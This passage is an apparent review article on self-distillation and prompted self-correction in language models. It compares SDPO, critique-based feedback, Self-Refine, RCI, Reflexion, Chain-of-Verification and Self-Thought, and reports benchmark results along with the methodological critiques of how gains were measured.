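The experiments tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on τ-bench Retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to complete tasks across several apps. In the τ-bench column, a task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

| Training | τ-bench Retail | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 16.7% |
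| SDPO | 30.4% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, with rewards | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| SELF | 38.7% | 32.1% |

When Guo and colleagues removed the prediction task from SELF, the student solved 29.4% of the τ-bench tasks and the teacher 30.1%. Access to the environment's response had hardly improved the teacher's performance, so the student could learn little from it. With the prediction task, the teacher solved 46.7% and the student 38.7%. Training on prediction without self-distillation lowered the student to 20.1%, below the untrained model, so learning to predict an action's result was not enough to choose good actions.

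More information did not always help either. SDPO's score fell from 30.4% to 22.5% when the teacher also received the true outcome and a success or failure label. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that raw feedback could make self-distillation worse when the model had only one attempt per prompt. In its proposed method, the teacher writes out why the attempt failed before guiding the student. Adding these reflections reduced the number of prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong.

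### Why a critique can beat a full solution

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique of the model's own steps worked better as feedback than a reference solution, even though the solution includes every step and the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 difficult maths problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution.

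| Training signal | Right answers out of 360 | Accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 71 | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Self-distillation from a reference solution | 110 | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Self-distillation from a step-by-step critique | 129 | 35.83% | 56.67% |

Training with the critique beat training with the reward by 16.11 points and training with the reference solution by 5.27. The smaller gap amounts to 19 answers on 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best result from any point in training, which makes small differences less reliable. The larger gap may be partly due to the student learning the teacher's habit of long reasoning as well as the content of the feedback. In both forms of self-distillation, the teacher ran in Qwen's "thinking" mode, which writes out its reasoning at length.

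A critique works better than a reference solution because of how each affects the teacher's token probabilities. A reference solution often takes a different route from the student's answer, with different notation and wording. A teacher given that solution assigns higher probability to its wording and lower probability to almost every token in the student's answer, even when the answer is entirely correct. Training then pushes the student away from correct steps merely because they are phrased differently. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) also describes how teacher and student can disagree strongly on tokens that have little to do with the feedback or the task.

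Kara and Ersoy's critic repeats the student's correct steps word for word, replaces the first wrong step with a correct one, and completes the solution from there. Language models tend to copy text in their context, so the teacher gives the repeated steps high probabilities. The critique leaves out the wrong step, so the teacher follows the correction at that point. The training signal is therefore positive before the error and strongly negative around it.

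Small changes to the critique spoiled this effect. The teacher copied the mistake when the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it. If the critic only said that a solution was correct, without repeating it, the teacher drifted toward other wording and penalised correct tokens. Similarly, when Hübotter and colleagues added the failed attempt to the teacher's context, the trained model's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Chain of hindsight is designed to block copying as a shortcut, but here the student learns from the teacher's copying which steps to keep.

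The method needs an attempt with something worth keeping. When a solution went wrong from the start and ran out of space, the critic had to write a full solution itself, and the training signal looked much like the one from a reference solution.

### What happens when the feedback is wrong

One of Kara and Ersoy's examples contains a bad correction. The question was how many solutions 2x + 3y = 763 has. The model looked for integer solutions and correctly answered that there are infinitely many. The reference answer was 127, which counts only solutions where neither number is negative, a condition missing from the question. The critic marked the model's reasoning as an error because it ignored this condition, and the teacher then gave that reasoning a lower probability.

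Critics can also reject a correct convention because it is unusual. In experiments for *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 mini struggled to accept reference answers that used base 9 instead of base 10. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on critiques may teach models to follow even incorrect ones.

Some wrong feedback does little harm, however. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher solutions from a stronger model, some with the right final answer and some with a wrong one. On text-only maths, self-distillation raised accuracy by 1.95 points with either kind. On maths problems with images, it raised accuracy by 3.69 points with right solutions and 2.98 with wrong ones. SFT on the same solutions to the image problems raised it by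 2.06 and 0.93 points, respectively.

SFT on a wrong solution trains the model to reproduce all of it, including the mistake. In self-distillation, the solution only changes the probabilities of tokens in the student's own answer, and right and wrong solutions changed most of these probabilities in nearly the same way. Their effects differed mainly near the final answer, which made up 0.7% of the tokens in the text problems and 2.3% in the image problems. In 69% of cases, the student reached its length limit before getting to the final answer.

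These errors were also mild. The stronger model had solved every problem at least once, so its wrong solutions probably contained mostly good reasoning. A critique that marks a correct step as wrong is probably more harmful, because it concentrates the training signal on that step, the same precision that makes a good critique useful.

### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

Hübotter and colleagues got their best-known result on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. But they trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back half of each problem's test cases during training.

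In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after 200 training steps.

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
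| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the problems they were trained on but did not make them better at programming in general. The larger Qwen model's performance fell less than the smaller one's but still did not improve. None of the models trained in these studies has more than 14 billion weights, so self-distillation might work differently in a much stronger model.

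Training on one subject with SDPO also lowered scores on others. After SDPO training on chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B's chemistry score rose from 41.3% to 77.7%, ahead of GRPO's 68.9%, but its average on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points. SDPO training on the other sciences lowered scores elsewhere by between 7.1 and 12.8 points, whereas GRPO training on any of the four sciences slightly improved scores in other areas. Hübotter and colleagues had found much less forgetting after SDPO training on coding, with the average on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and writing falling only from 43.5 to 42.4. The studies used different training tasks and tests, so the amount of forgetting may depend on both.

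On maths, some of the reported gains came mainly from the student learning to reason at length, and had little to do with the content of the feedback. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a method in which the teacher sees a reference solution and thinks at length, while the student answers with thinking mode off. Qwen3-8B's average on three competition sets rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. It rose to 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution.

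He, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* and trained students to move away from the teacher, with thinking mode off for both. A teacher that has seen the solution has less need to explore, so imitating it made the students' reasoning shorter and less accurate. Moving away from it made Qwen3-8B's answers nearly four times as long and raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths exam, from 26.5% to 73.8%. Accuracy still reached 71.5% when the teacher was given solutions to unrelated problems.

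These maths results are about reference solutions, which a model often does not need if it reasons for longer. They do not rule out a benefit from critiques of the model's own answer. In Song and colleagues' puzzles, replacing the critique with a verdict alone reduced the gain.

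## How do prompts get a model to revise its own answer?

The methods described so far change a model's weights. Developers can also prompt a model to criticise its answer and try again, without changing its weights. Researchers proposed several ways of doing this in 2023. These methods differ mainly in what the prompt for the second attempt contains.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, used one model to write an answer, criticise it and revise it. Each job has its own prompt with a few worked examples. For a model M and a task x, the steps are:

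- First answer: y₀ = M(p_first, x)
- Critique: cₜ = M(p_critique, x, yₜ)
- Revised answer: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_revise, x, y₀, c₀, …, yₜ, cₜ)

The software joins the texts in each bracket into a single prompt. The revision prompt includes every earlier answer and critique so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score, or after a set number of rounds (at most four in the main experiments).

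In one example, the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model's first answer is a Python loop that adds them one at a time. The critique is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, and the revised program returns `(n*(n+1))//2`. For N = 100, the loop makes 101 additions, since it starts from 0, while the formula takes three operations. Both programs are correct, so the revision improves only the speed.

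The model could already produce the formula, and it received no outside feedback that the loop was slow. But the prompts do include some human help. Madaan and colleagues wrote example critiques that identified a specific fault and proposed a fix, and for some tasks they listed the qualities to check.

### What Self-Refine improved

The experiments covered seven tasks and three OpenAI models that are now old. Sentiment reversal means rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion, and constrained writing means fitting 20 to 30 given words into a text. Each cell shows the score for first answers, then the score for revised ones.

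| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronyms | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Constrained writing | Coverage of given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
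| Code speed | Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School maths | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The average gain is 19 points, which the researchers report as about 20, but the preference scores inflate it. For these scores, a language model compared the first and revised answers side by side, and each side's score is the share of comparisons it won. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% and its first replies won 25.4%, a gap of 49 points. If revision had made no difference, each side would have won about half, so the revised replies were about 25 points above an even split. On the four tasks with other measures, the average gain was 13 points.

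The researchers also judged some pairs themselves without knowing which answer had been revised. In 100 conversations, they preferred GPT-4's revised reply 54 times and its first reply 16 times, with 30 ties. This supports the automated result, but the revised replies were generally more elaborate, and judges may favour elaborate replies.

The first answers may also have been weaker than they needed to be. The prompt for a first acronym contained only example titles and their acronyms. The critique prompt listed five qualities, including ease of pronunciation and a positive connotation, four of which were also in the judge's prompt. The model therefore saw most of the marking criteria only when it revised. In the dialogue task, one example reply in the first prompt was "That's just the way it is", which received 17 out of 30 in the critique prompt. Huang and colleagues later retested the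 constrained writing task with a better first prompt.

### How much the critique matters

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the content of the critique mattered by replacing it with a generic comment or removing it. For slow code, a specific critique might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", while a generic one might be "Improve the efficiency of the code".

| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
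|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Code speed | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |

Specific critiques gave the best results on all three tasks, but how much they helped varied widely. Without a critique, sentiment reversal failed completely, while the score for code speed fell by less than 3 points.

Further rounds usually brought smaller gains. Averaged over the three models, the code speed score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 and 28.8. The constrained writing score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. The sentiment reversal score rose by about a point in each round.

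A later version can also be worse than an earlier one. In one case, the model scored four successive acronyms at 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, because the next round could undo a change that made the acronym easier to say or spell. For this task, the software kept the highest-scoring version instead of the last one.

Revision usually failed because the critique was wrong. Among 35 failures at speeding up code and solving maths problems, the critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled a good critique in only 6%. It could sometimes recover from a poor critique, since a third of the 35 successes followed one that was partly wrong.

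Revision also did better than producing more first answers. Human judges preferred ChatGPT's revised answer to all four of its separately sampled first answers. But those samples were generated without critiques, so they also lacked any criteria the critique prompt supplied.

Weaker models struggled to critique and revise their own answers. Vicuna-13B, an open model, wrote reasonable first answers but often failed to produce a critique in the right format. When asked to revise, it repeated itself or invented a conversation. When ChatGPT critiqued and revised Vicuna's answers instead, the maths score rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, still far below the 74.8% that ChatGPT scored on its own first answers.

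### Recursive criticism and improvement

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, used a more general form of the same loop, called recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), whose prompts contain no task-specific criteria. They first prompted the model to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then to improve the answer based on those problems.

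In one example, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half as much as her brother, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The question asks how much they all have together. The model correctly worked out that the mother earns $30,000, but gave that as the total. In its critique, the model noted that the sum should include everyone, and it revised the answer to $45,000. It already had every figure it needed the first time, so the critique only redirected it to what the question asked.

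Kim and colleagues designed RCI mainly for agents that click and type on web pages. The agent writes a plan, criticises it and improves it. It then adjusts each action to fit the page's HTML, the code that describes its buttons and text, and puts the action into a form the software can execute. These later adjustments, called implicit RCI, skip the written critique but use new information about the current state of the page and the rules for valid actions. In the maths and common-sense tests, the only outside information was an oracle label that stopped the loop once the answer was right, and the gains depended on that label.

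Criticising a plan can also make an agent more likely to fail at a simple task. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) varied the number of rounds of critique and adjustment. Agents told to click a button succeeded every time without a critique, but only 84% to 92% of the time with one. On a task with checkboxes, one critique raised the success rate from 87–94% to 94–100%. The best number of rounds therefore depended on the task, and an agent would not know that number in advance for a new task.

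### Reflexion's stored lessons

Self-Refine and RCI usually edit an existing answer. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) instead has an agent start the task again with a written lesson from its last attempt. An evaluator first judges the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and writes down what to do differently. The software adds this lesson to the prompt for the next attempt and usually keeps only the last one to three lessons.

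One task in a text-based household simulation was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp there. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed. The recorded lesson was that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should find it before the mug. On the next attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

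The second attempt started with information the first had lacked, namely where the lamp was and which actions had failed. Under a simple rule, the agent gave up and wrote a lesson if it had repeated an action more than three times with the same response, or had taken more than 30 actions in total. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials. An agent that retried without keeping lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials.

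The source of feedback varied with the task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent found out whether its answer matched the known one, so those gains relied on an oracle label. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and received the results of running its code against them.

Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of the tests and the lessons separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 30 in a single attempt. It solved 26 with lessons but no tests, 30 with tests but no lessons, and 34 with both. Without test results, the agent could not tell when its code was right, so it kept editing and introduced errors. A difference of four problems is small, but it suggests that lessons helped only when the agent had test results to explain.

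Bad tests could mislead the Reflexion agent. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%, and only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong. On MBPP, another Python set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Reflexion also failed to improve an online shopping agent over four trials, because the agent did not write useful lessons about its failed searches.

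Developers still use the method. The smart-home agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adds a written plan to its memory when an action earns no reward, and keeps at most three plans.

### Checking a draft with separate questions

A general request for a critique doesn't specify what the model should check. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a more structured procedure for factual answers. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft where the answers contradict it.

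Suppose a model drafts a biography that says Marie Curie was born in Paris. A checking question would be "Where was Marie Curie born?" If the model answers "Warsaw," it has a contradiction to resolve. A model may state a fact correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in the middle of a long answer.

The method has three versions of the checking step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together. In the two-step version, it answers the questions from a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version uses a separate prompt for each question. Leaving out the draft matters because a model that can see a claim in it, such as "born in Paris", may simply repeat that claim.

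The revised answer can draw on these new answers, but they all come from the same model. If the model has wrongly learned that Curie was born in Paris, the check will confirm the mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for engineering, where answers often need detailed and current information that the model lacks.

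### Restating the task before solving it again

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Thought, a method that focuses on the task rather than the answer. The model writes a first answer and then a structured description of the problem. The description lists the key facts, the constraints, a more general version of the task, the inputs a Python program would need, and the form the answer should take. The model then solves the problem using this description.

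The researchers tested it on five sets of problems: making 24 from four numbers, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and the AIME maths exams from two years. The table shows average accuracy after one round. They ran Reflexion without any outside signal, so it relied on the model's own evaluation.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 30% | 34% | 73% | 69% |
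| Self-Refine | 25% | 36% | 70% | 61% |
| Reflexion, no outside signal | 23% | 34% | 72% | 55% |
| Self-Thought | 54% | 51% | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini's results on the game of 24 show the difference most clearly. Self-Refine corrected 18% of the model's wrong answers but made 63% of its right answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 38.8% to 25.5%. Self-Thought corrected 83% of the wrong answers and made only 5% of the right ones wrong, which raised accuracy to 87.8%. The gains were much smaller for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

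Self-Thought may have the model solve the problem again with better instructions rather than revise its first answer. The method's formal definition includes the first answer in the final prompt, but the prompt printed in the paper has places only for the task and its description. With the printed prompt, the first answer can affect the second only through that description.

Some of the improvement may also come from clarifying the form of the answer. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to make 24 from 4, 8, 11 and 13. It submitted the number 24 instead of an expression, and its working, (13 − 11) × 8 + 4, equals 20. In the first round, it changed the submission to that expression but left the arithmetic wrong. In the second, it gave (13 − 11) × (8 + 4), which equals 24.

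The structure of the description mattered more in some settings than in others. On the game of 24, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.8% with the full description but 26.5% when it wrote a plain summary of the game instead. GPT-4o scored 37.8% with the full description and 34.7% with the summary, although the full description still did much better on sorting words.

Wan and colleagues also report that Self-Thought matched or beat self-consistency, but Self-Thought used more model calls. They compared five rounds of Self-Thought with five sampled answers. Each round takes one call to describe the task and another to solve it, so five rounds plus the first answer take 11 calls.

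Self-Thought adds no outside information when a single model performs every step, but a version for smaller models gives them a task description that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The researchers chose this description from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its answer, and identifying those cases requires knowing the right answers. With GPT-4o-mini's description, Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy rose from 28% to 62%, compared with 44% when it wrote its own descriptions.

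### Why maths barely improved

Self-Refine's largest gains came on tasks where an answer can improve a little at a time. A reply can become more engaging without being perfect, and a text missing three required words improves when the model adds one of them. The model can also use the list of required words to see exactly what to look for.

A maths answer can be wrong because of a single error that nothing in the prompt identifies. In one worked example from Self-Refine's maths prompt, the task is to find the price of a cup when 20 dozen cups cost $1,200 less than six plates at $6,000 each. The faulty program sets the cup price equal to the plate price and returns $6,000. Every line runs and the variable names make sense, but a cup should cost (6 × 6,000 − 1,200) / 240, or $145. To find the mistake, the model has to work out the relationship it missed the first time.

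When prompted to critique its own code, ChatGPT found no problems in 94% of its solutions, although only 74.8% were correct and the prompt stated that the code contained an error. Even if all of its objections were to wrong solutions, it must have approved about three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Knowing that an answer was wrong helped only a little. When Madaan and colleagues used oracle labels to send only wrong solutions back for revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. Since no right answers were revised, this means the model fixed only about 13% of its errors.

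Checking an answer against a list of requirements does not guarantee an improvement. Wan and colleagues reproduce results from Cook and colleagues (2024), in which one round of Self-Refine lowered GPT-4o's instruction-following score from 73.3 to 62.8. Cook and colleagues' own method turns the request into yes-or-no questions, checks the answer against each one and uses only the failures as feedback. It raised the instruction-following score from 73.3 to 76.2 but left GPT-4o's reasoning score at 53.3.

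## Does asking a model to check its answer make it more accurate?

Self-Refine made dialogue more engaging and code faster but hardly changed maths scores. The reasoning gains from recursive criticism and improvement (RCI) depended on an oracle label that stopped the loop once the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues removed the label in 2023, accuracy fell. The models they tested are now several generations old, and results for newer ones are more mixed.

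### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues chose two tests on which RCI had shown large gains. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In the oracle condition, the researchers used the correct answer to determine when to stop the loop. In the intrinsic condition, the model decided whether to keep its answer without that information. They ran GPT-3.5 on the full tests and the other models on random samples of 200 questions from each.

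| Model and test | First answer | With oracle label | No label, one round | No label, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | – | 81.5% | 83.0% |
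| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | – | 37.5% | 36.5% |

When the software used the correct-answer label to decide which answers to send back for revision, it never sent back a right one, so revision could not lower the score. Accuracy fell in every row once the label was removed, and GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score halved in a single round.

Even the oracle gains can have little to do with self-criticism. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked an untried option at random after each wrong answer would fix half of the errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model actually reached.

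Reviewing its work helped GPT-3.5 on one GSM8K question and hurt it on another. In the first, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The model subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. After the review it reached the right answer, $24, although it wrongly identified the 0.75 figure, which is given in the question, as the error. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with this answer, it reported a nonexistent mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one.

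A prompt to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. In one version, they told the model that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". None of the three prompts they tried raised accuracy. With the best one, GPT-4-Turbo's score on each test was only one question out of 200 lower after two rounds, which is no evidence of harm. GPT-4's drop from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions and is much harder to attribute to chance.

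### Why earlier studies had found gains

Huang and colleagues traced the earlier successes to three flaws in how researchers had measured them. One was the use of oracle labels, which affected both RCI and Reflexion. Using these labels requires already having the right answer, which leaves little reason to ask a model for it. It also spares the models from deciding which answers to leave alone, which they did badly.

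Another problem was that some comparisons gave the methods unequal numbers of answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate improved reasoning, but they compared it with a vote among only three answers, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and gave self-consistency as many answers as the debate used. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

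| Answers generated | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scores half a point higher than the three-answer vote but more than five points lower than the nine-answer vote. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works mainly by finding the answer that most copies of the model agree on, which counting votes does more efficiently.

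The last flaw was a weak first prompt. In Self-Refine's constrained writing task, the first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of the given words, while the critique prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues ran these prompts on a later version of GPT-3.5, coverage of the given words rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after seven calls to the model, a smaller gain than in the original study. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that used all of the words. With that change, a single call covered 81.8% of the words, and Self-Refine's critique and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

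### Conditions for a fair test, and for success

Kamoi and colleagues turned these objections into general rules in their 2024 survey. They argue that "can models correct themselves?" combines several questions, each of which needs a different experiment. To test whether a model can improve its answers, with or without outside help, researchers have to start from its best possible first answers, produced with the same effort and information that the revision step will have. For example, if the reviser can use a search engine, the model needs one for its first answer too. To test whether self-correction is worth using, researchers can start from weak first answers, but the final answers have to beat those of strong alternatives such as self-consistency. An experiment that relies on oracle labels cannot answer any of these questions, because nobody could use the method in practice.

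By these rules, no earlier study had reliably shown that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks without help. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after fine-tuning on many examples, or on a few unusually suitable tasks. Answers to these tasks split into parts that are easier to check than the whole, such as the names in a list, which the model can verify one at a time.

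They concluded that the main obstacle was critique, since models could often rewrite an answer when given good feedback but could not produce that feedback themselves. Two years later, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes intrinsic self-correction as "mixed and often negative" across published tests of arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. In every comparison it lists, an outside check or a stronger source of feedback improved on the baseline.

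### Newer models improve on some tasks

Stav and colleagues got a more favourable result in June 2026 by choosing tasks on which a second look might help. They tested five models on satisfiability (SAT) problems, hard reasoning tasks from BBEH, expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games. For SAT and the games, a single prompt told the model to check its answer and revise it if necessary. For BBEH and HLE, the model first wrote a separate critique, as in the 2023 tests. The model had no tools, labels or other outside help.

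The table gives accuracy in percent before and after revision. The Gemini Pro column combines two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study, so Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it on HLE.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
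| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Revision produced a statistically significant gain on every benchmark, including the games, when results from the five models were pooled. Scores improved in 31 of the 35 model-benchmark combinations, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant on their own.

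Revision worked unusually well on SAT problems, where Stav and colleagues report that it removed 65.66% of the errors on average. The share ranged from just under half for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had made seven errors. Revision also changed few correct SAT answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large had the worst result of the five models, spoiling 6% of the problems it had solved. By comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled 38% of its correct answers on BBEH's multiple-choice questions.

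To see what made a task suitable for revision, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score BBEH's 23 sub-tasks for how easily someone could check an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, and puzzles about who is lying gained 13.4. Film recommendations, which scored low on both scales, lost 4.3 points.

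The pattern has exceptions. A task about geometric shapes scored 90 out of 100 for reasoning and still lost 2.1 points. Most of the correlations were weaker for individual models, although Claude Haiku 4.5's reached 0.68 for ease of checking. The correlation with ease of checking was significant for only three of the five models, and the correlation with reasoning was significant for only two. Starting accuracy does not seem to explain the result, since its correlation with the gain across sub-tasks was only 0.05.

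Zhang's study of open models also found large differences between tasks. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Five revision prompts all lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, and the most neutral one lowered it least. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, so a model has little to recalculate and can change its answer only to the opposite one.

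### When the model changes nearly everything

In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from others. Stav and colleagues had the clue-giver reconsider each clue before the partner saw it. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues, so it almost never kept a good first clue, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

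But frequent changes are not always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved from 1.198 to 1.289. Claude also did not change its answers often in every task, and in Hangman it changed only 2.1% of its guesses. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high rate of change as a sign of a problem with the prompt or the task.

Whether many changes help or hurt depends on how many right answers there are to lose. On the HLE questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started with 33 right answers out of 200. Revision fixed 31 of the 167 wrong ones and broke 17 of the 33 right ones, so the fix rate f was 18.6% and the break rate b was 51.5%. Revision helps when f / b is larger than p / (1 − p), where p is the first accuracy:

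0.186 / 0.515 = 0.36, and 0.165 / 0.835 = 0.20

The condition holds, and accuracy rose by 7 points even though the model changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones. If it corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, revision would stop helping once first-answer accuracy reached about 27%. A model that started at 50% would lose about 16 points.

Some of the HLE gain may also be due to chance, because a model that does worse than guessing can raise its score simply by picking again. These questions have at least five options, so guessing would get at most about 20% right. Four of the five models started below that level, in part because HLE's makers had kept questions that earlier models got wrong.

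One way to keep the gains and avoid the losses is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether to revise the first answer based on features such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% when keeping every first answer, 72.3% when revising every answer, and 86.0% when following the classifier. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and following the classifier produced none of that gain. The classifier also needs training questions with known answers, and Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

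### Do the new gains survive the old objections?

Stav and colleagues avoided oracle labels and checked that their revision prompts contained no task information or constraints that the first prompts lacked. But the revision prompts gave more advice on how to do the task. The first SAT prompt asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause, and the revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. For BBEH's open questions, the first prompt described the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact string or number. The later prompts asked it to examine its reasoning and write a new solution.

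A model that first answered briefly might therefore have improved because it then worked through the problem, which a better first prompt could also have achieved. The Gemini Pro results fit this explanation, since those models reason at length before answering and gained between 1.1 and 1.4 points on BBEH and HLE, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained up to 11.7.

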